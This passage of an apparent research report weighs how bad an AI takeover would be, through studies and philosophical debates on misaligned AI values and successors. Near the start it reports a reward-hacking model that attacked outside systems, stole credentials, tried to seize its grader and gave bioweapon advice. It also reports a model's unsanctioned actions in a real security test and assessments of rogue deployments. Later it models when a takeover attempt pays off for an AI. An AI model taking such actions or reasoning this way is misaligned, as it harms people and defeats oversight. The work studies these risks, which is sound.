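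A larger experiment produced a different kind of mismatch. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's large models on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on, to see what a real training run might produce if a developer had made little effort to prevent cheating. The original model had never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in their simulations, but the new one, which they called Hacker-Opus, did so repeatedly.

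In one simulation, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and must not attack anything outside the test. It described another organisation's systems as real, then attacked them anyway. In another simulation, it stole credentials and tried to take over the program that would grade its work. In a third, it read notes from an earlier agent that had decided against an attack for ethical reasons, then carried out an attack itself to get the answers. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

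Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score and no particular wish to hurt anyone. In these simulations, it harmed people outside the test only because they were obstacles to a higher score. Of these systems, it comes closest to a paperclip maximiser, because it would harm others to raise a test score that is worth nothing by human standards.

The resemblance is limited, though, because Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a task had no clear grader. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued rewards beyond the current task. A paperclip maximiser would pursue paperclips in every situation and plan centuries ahead to get them. Hacker-Opus seems to have had an arbitrary aim in some situations and fairly ordinary aims in the rest, so no single row of the table describes it.

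It is hard to predict what a much more capable version would do. An AI that wanted only a high score on its current task would have no use for distant galaxies once the task was over. But it might still seize control of anything that could lower the score in the meantime, including the people able to switch it off. Its short-term focus would also offer less protection if developers gave it tasks lasting years. Alternatively, more training might have given Hacker-Opus a longer-term goal that the researchers' tests would not have revealed. The researchers report that ordinary tests of behaviour gave little sign that anything was wrong with it.

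*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports similar behaviour outside a simulation. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Qi and colleagues modelled one of their simulations on this incident and tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible cause of such behaviour. Their experiment shows that reward hacking can produce the behaviour, but does not establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

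### Harmless aims or limited abilities

An AI may do little damage because its aims are good, or because it is not yet able to do much. Both explanations fit the same record of behaviour. If the aims are good, greater ability should do no harm and may do a lot of good, but if limited ability is what protects people, that protection will shrink as AI improves.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that had gone unnoticed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the present risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz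 (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming its conclusion.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also veto it, although the company removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. These limits make the review weak evidence that the models are safe. They cast less doubt on the reviewers' explanation for the low risk, because that explanation was unflattering to Anthropic's alignment work.

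Anthropic acknowledged that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would look harmless in most of the available evidence, regardless of how it would act with real power.

METR had assessed ability and inclination separately in a broader study earlier in the year, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models for the study. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means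 to make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

METR used "motive" to mean only that agents might attempt something harmful. An AI might start a rogue deployment to cheat on a task, to protect people from what it considers a mistake, or to hurt them. The risk of losing control could be about the same in all three cases, but the value of the resulting future could be very different.

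## Whether an AI's own satisfaction would count as value

An AI that gains control of the future may be able to suffer or to enjoy getting what it wants. If so, its own well-being affects how good that future is.

In 2018 Christiano distinguished whether an AI is a moral patient, so that mistreating it would be wrong, from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. People often confuse these questions, but the answers can differ. A cruel dictator can feel pain, and nobody should torture him, but that is no reason to help him build an empire. An AI with no feelings might want everyone to flourish, and it could be good for that AI to get what it wants even if it is not a moral patient.

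Christiano thought the second question matters more for the long-run future, and worried that compassionate people would start by arguing for AI welfare and end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), for instance, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have robust agency, and that companies should start checking for this. Someone can accept both claims and still not want any of these systems to run the world.

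Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they do, as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create, though he regards neither comparison as close to the truth. The AIs spreading through space could be like automated children making strange art, or like an automated PepsiCo maximising some strange version of profit. Developers will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, and an automated PepsiCo might become better than people at seeming human, so that anyone who objected to giving it power would look like a monster. He also accepts that people could make the opposite mistake and treat AIs terribly when they deserve better.

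### Good successors

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. When he forced himself to name a figure, he guessed that misaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would make up for about 25 per cent of what people lose by failing to align them. He thought further reflection could move this to zero or to more than 90 per cent. An average of 0.25 is well below 0.9, but it could mean either that about 28 per cent of misaligned AIs are worth 0.9 and the rest nothing, or that none comes close to 0.9.

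One reader noted that the future may still have value after human extinction. If aliens would otherwise settle the same galaxies and live well there, an AI that took those galaxies and did nothing of value with them would be worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth.

To show that at least some misaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano described a way of building one that he called implausible. People would simulate an Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produced a civilisation. When that civilisation was slightly less advanced than ours, they would show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated people might run a thousand times faster than us, so they would soon overtake us.

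The outcome could be good because of what the successors do here. Beings with a history like ours might value much the same things, and Christiano doubts it would matter if their planet were 10 per cent smaller.

Handing over our world could also turn out well if every civilisation facing a dangerous AI transition did the same. Each would give up its own world and get a new one inside somebody else's simulation, and all of them would avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit this by accepting new worlds without giving up their old ones. Christiano's solution is to test the simulated civilisation and hand over only if it would do the same in our place. If one in ten would, people would need about ten attempts to find one. He adds that we might be the simulated civilisation ourselves, in which case our willingness to hand over might get us out of the simulation.

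Readers objected that a civilisation that would hand control to anyone is a poor choice of successor, because its own successor could be anything. People would therefore have to check that their successor would check its own successor. That requires predicting what one alien society would predict about another, which one reader thought might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano was more hopeful, because people could rerun the simulation under many conditions and watch what its inhabitants did. Readers also objected that rerunning evolution would repeat the suffering it involves, which is a serious harm by most standards.

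The cooperative argument does not support an AI that seizes power, because the argument depends on people choosing to hand over control to a recipient they have tested. The direct argument applies to beings that evolved much as we did, and a language model did not. The thought experiment therefore makes it plausible that good successors could exist, but gives little reason to expect a failed attempt at alignment to produce one.

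Another reader objected that a good successor is just an aligned AI, since we would be glad of the result only if its values resembled ours. This is partly a dispute about words. By Christiano's definition, a simulated civilisation would not be aligned, because it would pursue its own ends and not an operator's. In this report's terms, a good successor has a value mismatch with its makers that causes little value loss. Christiano still prefers an aligned AI to one that is probably a good successor, because an aligned AI would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

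### Barnett's utilitarian argument

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to misaligned AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he gives a three-premise argument about what a total utilitarian should think of them.

1. Total utilitarianism counts welfare equally wherever it occurs, so it gives no special weight to human preferences.
2. Misaligned AIs may well be conscious, and they would get much of what they want.
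3. People in control of AI would not aim at the greatest total welfare either.

Conclusion: for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral.

Barnett put the chance that alignment work is harmful by this standard at more than 30 per cent. He thinks alignment is much more clearly valuable under other moral views.

The first premise correctly describes the theory. But a total utilitarian still has reason to care which preferences win, because some would lead to far more happy beings than others. Barnett accepts this. He says his conclusion would fail if alignment made future beings much more likely to be conscious, or made those in charge much more likely to create conscious beings. He thinks neither is clear.

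### Would misaligned AIs be conscious?

Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to be the system, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*. Barnett thinks it probably arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice in such different nervous systems, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Barnett adds that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a system processes information, and machines could process information in the same way as animals.

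Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was less confident. Animals have to learn and act with the same brain, and pain and pleasure seem important for learning. AI developers can separate learning from acting. In the usual training method, an outside procedure adjusts the network and the model never receives the reward as an input, so it is hard to see how the model would experience the reward. Shah gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance that something like this explains pleasure and pain in animals and would not carry over to AIs, and called the number very made-up.

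Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Losing the Future* (2025), another supplement to their book. Their best guess is that consciousness is unnecessary for efficient thought. The chess computer Deep Blue estimated its chances of winning, and giving it pleasure and pain would not have made it play better. They also recall enthusiasts who wrongly insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. They suspect that consciousness is likewise only one of many ways to think efficiently.

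Both sides extrapolate a long way. Octopuses are evidence that evolution tends to arrive at consciousness, but octopuses and people evolved under constraints that engineers can avoid. Deep Blue is evidence that a machine can play chess without consciousness, but chess is a very narrow task. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether the most efficient kind of self-reflection is conscious.

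Their stronger argument is that an AI that began without consciousness would have little reason to acquire it later, while one that began with it might remove it unless consciousness served its goals or the AI valued it for its own sake. When pressed for a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. So even if Barnett is right about the first misaligned AIs, the galaxies they settled might contain little experience.

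### Happiness as a by-product

Barnett suggested that economic efficiency would largely determine how much consciousness AIs have, whether or not people keep control. If conscious workers are the cheapest, there will be many of them either way.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thought this missed where most of the value would come from. He expects that agents who set out to create good lives could get vastly more value from each unit of computing power than economic activity would produce by accident. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018, writing that even if the things an AI wants to exist happen to have valuable experiences, there probably won't be enough of those experiences to matter much, because nobody is optimising for them.

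Invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose a future that devotes all its resources to the best possible experiences is worth 1. If people control the future, waste nine tenths of the resources and devote the rest to such experiences, it is worth 0.1. If an AI uses everything for paperclips, but 1 per cent of its resources happen to support conscious minds whose experiences are a hundredth as valuable per unit of resources as the best possible ones, the future is worth 0.0001, a thousandth as much as the one people control.

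The comparison changes if the AI might want happy minds for their own sake. A one-in-ten chance that it would devote everything to the best possible experiences would make the AI's future worth about 0.1 in expectation, as much as the human one. Greenblatt doubts that the AI's future would be worth that much, even if the AI had this goal. Two agents who both try to maximise good experiences can disagree so much about which are best that each considers the other's results a hundred times less efficient. In that case, the one-in-ten chance is worth only about 0.001. But people might disagree with one another just as much, which would reduce the value of the human future too.

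Barnett replied that a selfish AI could also aim at happiness, and that a utilitarian should value intense bliss it gave itself as highly as bliss it created for someone else. Greenblatt accepted that selfish happiness counts, but expected too little of it, because an agent that cares only about its own experience has no reason to create trillions of others. He also thought that present training methods are more likely to make AIs care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences. The by-product argument is therefore strong against an AI whose goals have nothing to do with experience, but much weaker against one that wants to feel good and make copies of itself.

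### What people would do instead

Barnett's third premise plausibly describes people now. Few are total utilitarians. Most of the conscious beings that people deliberately create are animals they want to eat. People also like to preserve wild places, which a utilitarian might prefer to cover with data centres full of happy minds, and they increasingly choose small, rich families over large, poorer ones. An AI might have fewer of these inclinations. It might also, as the human-data premise suggests, pick up moral ideas from human writing, including utilitarian ones.

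Greenblatt objects that how people behave now is a poor guide to what they would do after reflecting for a very long time with much better minds. The few who care about creating good lives might also get most of the computing power through trade, if everyone else mainly wants status and bids for land on Earth or the most impressive stars.

Shah offered a small model of why it is risky to let new values replace existing ones. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including his own. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole gives his values a weight of one in a thousand. A misaligned AI holds some number of sets, S, drawn at random from the million. The chance that his is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. The expected weight is therefore

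(S ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ S) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000

This is a thousand times lower than under the aligned AI, no matter how many sets of values the misaligned AI holds. A utilitarian can run the same calculation using utilitarianism instead of Shah's values.

Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same of the next human generation, whose values we do not know either. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah replied that he would worry about values drifting, but much less, because he shares far more background with future people than with an AI. Barnett also denied that utilitarianism is one arbitrary option among a million. He compared it to pyramids, which many civilisations might build because the shape is simple. The wish to create many good experiences is a simple idea too, at least for a being that has experiences. Shah thought that some people become utilitarians in important part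 because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and he saw no particular reason to expect empathy in an AI.

The model's figures are made up, so they are not evidence that human control is a thousand times better. Greenblatt himself guessed that, by his standards, control by other people would reduce value by a factor of 5 to 20, and control by misaligned AI by a factor of 20 to 100. Human control is four times better if we compare his low guesses, and five times better if we compare his high ones. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the difference between a good future and a worthless one.

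Part of the disagreement came from the word "unaligned". Barnett was picturing AIs that developers had trained to be agreeable and useful but whose preferences differed from their users', as an employee's differ from an employer's. Shah said he might well agree if Barnett meant this, but he would call it fairly successful alignment. The comparison with an employee is less reassuring for an AI that has taken over the world, because its training evidently failed to teach it not to take over.

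Barnett shows that a utilitarian cannot treat an AI-run future as empty just because the AI's goals look arbitrary. He does not show that alignment is neutral from a utilitarian view, because that would require misaligned AIs to be about as likely as people to create happy minds on purpose. The main support for that assumption is that we know little about what such AIs would want.

### The contented paperclip makers

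Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip maximisers who get real satisfaction from each new paperclip. He says that a person's desire for a luxury watch seems no more worthy in itself than a desire for a paperclip, but we still think it matters whether the person is satisfied. How good this civilisation is depends on what makes a life go well. The main theories are hedonism, on which only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters; preference satisfaction, on which it matters whether people get what they want; and objective-list theories, on which things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them.

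| Theory of welfare | Conscious and contented makers | The same makers without consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good, in proportion to their pleasure | Worth nothing |
| Preference satisfaction | Good, if wanting paperclips counts towards their own welfare | Good only if a being can have desires that matter without feeling |
| Objective list | Somewhat good, but probably missing much of the list | Worth nothing if every item requires experience, otherwise a little |

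For a hedonist, the makers' pleasure is as good as anyone's, but the matter in the paperclips is wasted. If each maker weighs a tonne and turns a million tonnes of matter into paperclips, only about a millionth of the matter is part of a being that feels pleasure. The civilisation could be much better than the present world and still fall far short of what a hedonist would do with the same galaxies. Its happiness also may not last, because if the makers wanted only paperclips for their own sake, they would give up pleasure if doing so let them produce more.

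Preference satisfaction often leads to similar conclusions to hedonism, because people usually want what they expect to make them happy. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the writer estimates that his own selfish preferences match his happiness about 90 per cent of the time. The theories lead to different conclusions if somebody deceives the makers, for example by keeping them in a simulation where they have never made a real paperclip. A hedonist thinks they have lost nothing, but on a preference view they have lost almost everything, because they wanted paperclips and there are none.

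Anyone who holds a preference view also has to decide which desires are about the maker's own life. The philosopher David Sobel argues against counting every preference, including those that come from patriotism or morality, as part of a person's own wellbeing. If they all counted, nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own wellbeing for a moral cause, since doing what she most wanted would always benefit her. A maker might melt itself down to produce one last box of paperclips. This may be the best thing that could happen to it if every preference counts, but if only desires about its own life count, it has destroyed itself without benefiting from it. On this narrower view, a civilisation of makers that cared only about the number of paperclips in the universe might get what it wanted and have very little welfare.

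On an objective-list theory, the makers could have some of what makes human lives good. They would be skilled, would presumably know a lot about metal, and might be fond of one another. Whether they had love, art or curiosity would depend on whether these helped production or came with their other traits. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this view, since they think a universe of nothing but pleasure would probably be a tragedy compared with a richer one.

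If the makers behaved the same way but were not conscious, they would still plan, build factories and seem pleased with each shipment. A hedonist would then see no value in their apparent satisfaction, but its value is debatable under the other theories.

*Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes philosophical views on which an entity can deserve moral consideration for its desires and goals even if it is not conscious. On such a view, it would still matter whether the makers got their paperclips. In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen instead ties desire to feeling, so makers that felt nothing would have no desires of the kind that affect welfare. A reader objected that this leaves out much of what we ordinarily call wanting, such as a calm judgement that something is worth pursuing. An unconscious maker might have something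 like that judgement. It is harder to believe that this would give anyone a reason to build more such makers, because one could then do enormous good by writing simple programs with easily met goals.

Even a being without welfare might have some claim on us. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* draws on a distinction between two overlapping parts of morality, benefiting others and respecting them. If respect does not depend on welfare, it might be wrong to enslave the unconscious makers even though nothing could make their lives go better or worse. This would be a reason to treat existing makers decently, but it would not make a universe full of them valuable. Christiano's distinction applies here too, since an AI could deserve something from us even if we have no reason to want its plans to succeed.

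### Loyalty to humanity

Suppose the makers are conscious and happier than people could ever be, and they want Earth's iron. A strict hedonist might have to side with them. *AI sentience and welfare misalignment risk* argues more generally that maximising AI welfare could be good by some utilitarian standards and bad for humanity, because AIs and humans would draw on the same scarce resources.

In a lecture called "The Human Prejudice", the moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people may side with humanity without claiming to be worth more. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), by Christopher Grau, sets out and defends his argument. Williams thought that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. When we rescue a person before a dog, we need only be showing that people matter more to us. Critics call this a prejudice and propose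 that we care about some better property, such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we care about them, being human can matter for the same reason. If the critic answers that they are simply better, the critic is assuming that the universe has a point of view. In a University of Oregon announcement of the lecture, Williams described the critics' mistake as an attempt "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

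He tested the idea by imagining aliens who are wiser and better than us and who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He thought that people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might resist absorption by a larger one. Someone who ranked beings only by their properties might have to help the aliens.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way, and that one can think suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic order. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists have usually tried to justify themselves with false claims about ability, while most people feel they need no further reason to care about a human being. This explains how the attitudes differ but does not show that loyalty to the species is justified. The teaching notes *Bernard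 Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, and suggest that the badness of suffering is a better starting point for ethics than species membership.

Even if Williams is right, his argument is about whose side to take, not how much the makers' happiness is worth. He thought people had good reason to extend their sympathies to animals, and the same could apply to AIs. So a person could regard the makers' civilisation as good in itself and still refuse to let it have the planet.

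### Replacement by design

By contrast, Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, and can do so with fewer resources, we should let humanity die out and leave the world to them.

Shiller begins with a principle that most people accept, that we should not greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. Few people are convinced by the objection that our descendants cannot complain about a warmer planet because different policies would have led to different people being born. Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If so, he argues, we also have reason to make future lives much better when we can do so with little sacrifice, and this reasoning does not require those lives to be human.

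Shiller's proposal rules out force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty. He answers the objection that human imperfections make life richer by arguing that designers could include whichever imperfections help, and that we are unlikely to have the ideal amount of illness and cruelty by luck. He also offers to keep a few small human communities for those who value variety.

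The argument relies on two assumptions about technology: that designers can give artificial minds every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that they can leave out human vices comparatively easily. Shiller accepts that sceptics may read the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. With a misaligned AI, either the second assumption has failed or the designers got something they did not choose. Shiller's reasons for welcoming replacement therefore do not apply to an AI that takes over, because nobody has made sure that it can fall in love and write novels like the successors he describes.

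The condition that we must lose little by being replaced also excludes a violent takeover. It may exclude more than Shiller intends, because if loyalty to humanity is as deep as Williams believed, many people would count the end of the species as a very great loss, even if it came slowly and nobody suffered. Shiller thinks this attachment is a bias like favouring one's own race, and that we should set it aside when we judge the argument.

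## How the distinction changes the case for worrying about AI

Shiller's planned replacement and a violent AI takeover could both end with no humans and a universe run by machines. Someone who welcomes one and dreads the other must care about something more specific than human extinction. Warnings about AI often run together four claims:

1. AI systems take control of the future without human consent.
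2. Humans die, perhaps all of them.
3. The long-term future is worthless.
4. The long-term future is less good than it could have been.

None of these claims follows from another, except that a worthless future is also less good than it could have been. An AI might take over and leave everyone alive with a few galaxies to live in. An engineered virus might kill everyone without an AI taking over. People might stay in control and still waste most of what they had. The claims also need different evidence. Tests of whether AI agents can escape their developers' control help estimate the chance of a takeover, but they don't show what the agents would do after taking over.

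Losing control can mean several things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses influence over where civilisation goes. People left with a few galaxies would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales thinks the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, though he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

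### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom's 2012 definition of an existential risk covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that neither definition is about the human species as such.

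An AI that replaced us would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so Bostrom's concern is whether the civilisation it built would be desirable. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he counts any new moral agents we create as part of "humanity". On his view, whether an AI that replaced us would continue humanity's potential therefore depends on whether it could respond to moral reasons.

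| Outcome | Bostrom's definition | Ord's definition |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over for good, spares everyone and fills space with paperclips | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Every human dies, and AIs that respond to moral reasons build an excellent civilisation | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Every human dies, and contented AIs that cannot respond to moral reasons fill space | Depends on how desirable their civilisation is | Catastrophe |
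| People keep control and achieve half of what they could have | Probably not, because the loss is not drastic | Not a catastrophe if they could still do better |

Both definitions concern the long-term future, so the deaths of eight billion people do not make the second outcome an existential catastrophe. An AI takeover could therefore be unacceptable without being an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition also has the odd consequence, which Convergence Analysis accepts, that an existential catastrophe might not be bad at all, because beings unrelated to humanity could create as much value in our place.

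It is harder to say when a merely disappointing future counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise get one worth 1, which gives an expected value of 10.9. If some event cuts the chance of the better future to one in a thousand, that future is still possible, so humanity's potential is arguably intact. But the expected value has fallen to about 1.1, a loss of about 90 per cent. On the expected-value definition, an AI could cause an existential catastrophe just by making a good future much less likely.

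### Where value fragility matters

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly different values will be worth little by one's own. It plays a different role in each part of the case for worrying about AI, and Carlsmith considers three of these roles.

The distinction between value mismatch and value destruction is central to judging what an AI would do after a takeover. The orthogonality thesis shows only that bad goals are possible. Carlsmith compares this to a gun that can shoot at many targets, which doesn't mean that people can't aim it. But if value is fragile, the acceptable targets are very small, and imperfect aim is likely to ruin the long-term future.

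But if an AI could take over very easily, we hardly need fragility to explain why it would. Suppose a human-run future would give the AI 99 per cent of what it wanted. It could still gain by seizing the last 1 per cent if it were almost certain to succeed. If it had many ways of taking over, it could probably also find one that broke none of its own rules. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning could apply even to a very virtuous AI, unless its virtues included a strong aversion to taking power.

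Yudkowsky has described one approach to alignment that, if it worked, would give people a future they valued but no longer controlled. Developers would build a "Sovereign" whose goals exactly match what people would want on reflection, and it would optimise the galaxies without letting anyone stop it.

Fragility matters again when a takeover is risky. An AI with slightly different values may regard a human-run future as worthless, just as people may regard an AI-run future as worthless. If it does, it has little to lose by trying to take over.

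### When a risky takeover is worth attempting

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and values a future run by people at v. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p to it, so it gains by trying only if

p > v ÷ 100

Any chance of success above 5 per cent is enough if a human-run future is worth 5 to the AI, but the chance has to be above 90 per cent if that future is worth 90.

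Carlsmith's framework also includes how much the AI dislikes failure and how much it dislikes what an attempt would require it to do. The table gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile for the AI.

| The AI's situation | Human-run future worth 5 | Human-run future worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Success is worth 100 and failure 0 | 5% | 90% |
| It dislikes the necessary methods, so success is worth only 80 | 6% | Never worthwhile |
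| Failure is worth −50 | 37% | 93% |
| It must share power with nine other AIs, so success is worth only 10 | 50% | Never worthwhile |

A dislike of harmful methods completely deters an AI that is already nearly satisfied, but barely restrains one that expects little from people. Fear of failure works the other way, restraining an AI most when it has little to lose.

The AI in the top row that values a human-run future at 5 might act long before it could be confident of winning. If it tried as soon as its chance passed 5 per cent, about 19 in 20 attempts would fail. Some failed attempts would still do great harm, but people might also get warnings that they would not get from an AI that waited until it was almost sure to win.

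Carlsmith thinks the paperclip maximiser makes a low value for v seem more natural than it is. The maximiser wants only ever more resources, for as long as the universe lasts. A real AI might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a small amount of resources. It might also care mostly about its current task or about following instructions, and so gain little from controlling distant galaxies.

### Sharing power and trading

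People could also raise v deliberately. Carlsmith suggests caring about how things go for AIs, and setting up institutions that guarantee them an acceptable future if they don't take over. This takes few resources if an AI is easily satisfied. One galaxy might be worth 90 to such an AI, whereas an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would get only 10 from a tenth of the universe.

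The AI would have to believe the offer. If it thinks people are equally likely to keep a promise worth 90 or leave it with a future worth 5, the offer is worth 47.5 to it, and it will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 47.5 per cent.

Sharing power with an AI can also backfire. Suppose an AI values a human-run future at 5 and has a 4 per cent chance of taking over, so it does not try. People then give it factories and computers, which raise the value of cooperating to 15 but also raise its chance of taking over to 20 per cent, making an attempt worthwhile. Promising it distant galaxies instead would not raise that chance, but the AI would have more reason to doubt the promise.

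Barnett is more hopeful about ordinary trade. He points out that people call an AI "aligned" both when it does what someone wants because it shares their values and when it does so because they have made a deal. The AI that designs bridges in return for paperclips is aligned only in the second sense. Barnett imagines AIs that own property, earn wages and buy what they want, while people live on investments and welfare payments. The AIs would have reasons not to rob people. Theft would weaken the laws that protect the AIs' own property, and each AI would expect newer models to overtake it one day, so it would not want stealing from the old and weak to become normal.

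This might work well among many AIs of roughly equal power. It is less convincing for an AI that can keep upgrading itself and so avoid becoming obsolete, or for one strong enough not to need the law.

Even if trade succeeded, it would resolve only some of people's worries about AI. It could prevent a violent takeover and keep people alive and comfortable, but Barnett accepts that the universe might eventually fill with beings whose preferences we do not share. An AI that shared people's values would address the long-term future more directly, but Barnett thinks it would be much harder to build.

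### One outcome, several kinds of failure

Discussions of AI risk often sort disasters by who wanted the result: the people involved (misuse), the AI but not its makers (misalignment), or nobody in power (accident). Grace argues that the case of Bob, who knowingly traded a long human future for a business-planning AI, fits all three categories. The AI had aims that nobody intended, and legislators or the AI's makers may have accidentally let Bob make that choice.

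Bob's purchase leads to a worthless future without any violent seizure of power, and he need not be unusually wicked. Grace compares him to business owners who use petrol vehicles even though they expect climate change to be a catastrophe in hundreds of years. Since the outcome required both his choice and the AI's aims, either better alignment or a law against buying such systems could have prevented it. Calling it misuse or misalignment would not show which remedy was easier.

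### How an AI catastrophe differs from an asteroid

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above everything else, because the future could contain so many good lives. Barnett objects that people who apply this argument to AI often confuse existential risk with humans being replaced by another form of life. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no successor, while an AI that did so would probably go on to build a civilisation across space.

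The difference doesn't matter much to someone who cares only about people now alive, because everyone dies in both cases. For a total utilitarian it could matter a great deal. Greenblatt roughly guesses that a future under human control would be four or five times as valuable as one under misaligned AI. On those figures, an AI takeover would lose 75 to 80 per cent of the value that an asteroid would destroy. If the two futures are about equally good, as Barnett suggests they may be, a takeover would lose almost nothing by the total utilitarian's standard.

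Human extinction caused by an AI could also be worse than extinction caused by an asteroid. As Bostrom noted, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had gone, and an AI that kept acquiring resources could prevent that. If the AI filled space with suffering, the result would be worse than no successor at all.

### What alignment and delay are worth

Barnett compares three moral perspectives, and they lead him to different conclusions about aligning AI and about delaying it.

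| What matters | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare over the long term | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear |
| The survival of the human species | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses any significant risk to the species |
| People alive now | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three |

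Barnett rejects the second perspective. Someone who held it might delay a cure for ageing by a hundred years, letting billions of people die early, to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. He finds the other two more compelling, so he supports useful alignment work but generally not a pause.

His figure of one in three comes from the economist Chad Jones, who modelled the trade-off between economic growth and extinction. If each doubling of people's consumption benefits them equally, then in Jones's model the large gains AI might bring are worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption soon stops mattering much, the risk worth taking is far lower, unless AI also greatly extends people's lives.

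Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, as well as on how large that risk is. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose AI would have prevented all those deaths. Counting only the lives of people now alive, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 would do much better, even though 10 per cent is far below one in three. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit people now alive if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

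A much smaller reduction in risk can justify a short delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to allow more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. By the same arithmetic, delaying all the benefits of AI by six weeks would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One company's delay would probably postpone fewer benefits than that, but it might also reduce the risk by less.

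### Keeping the choice open

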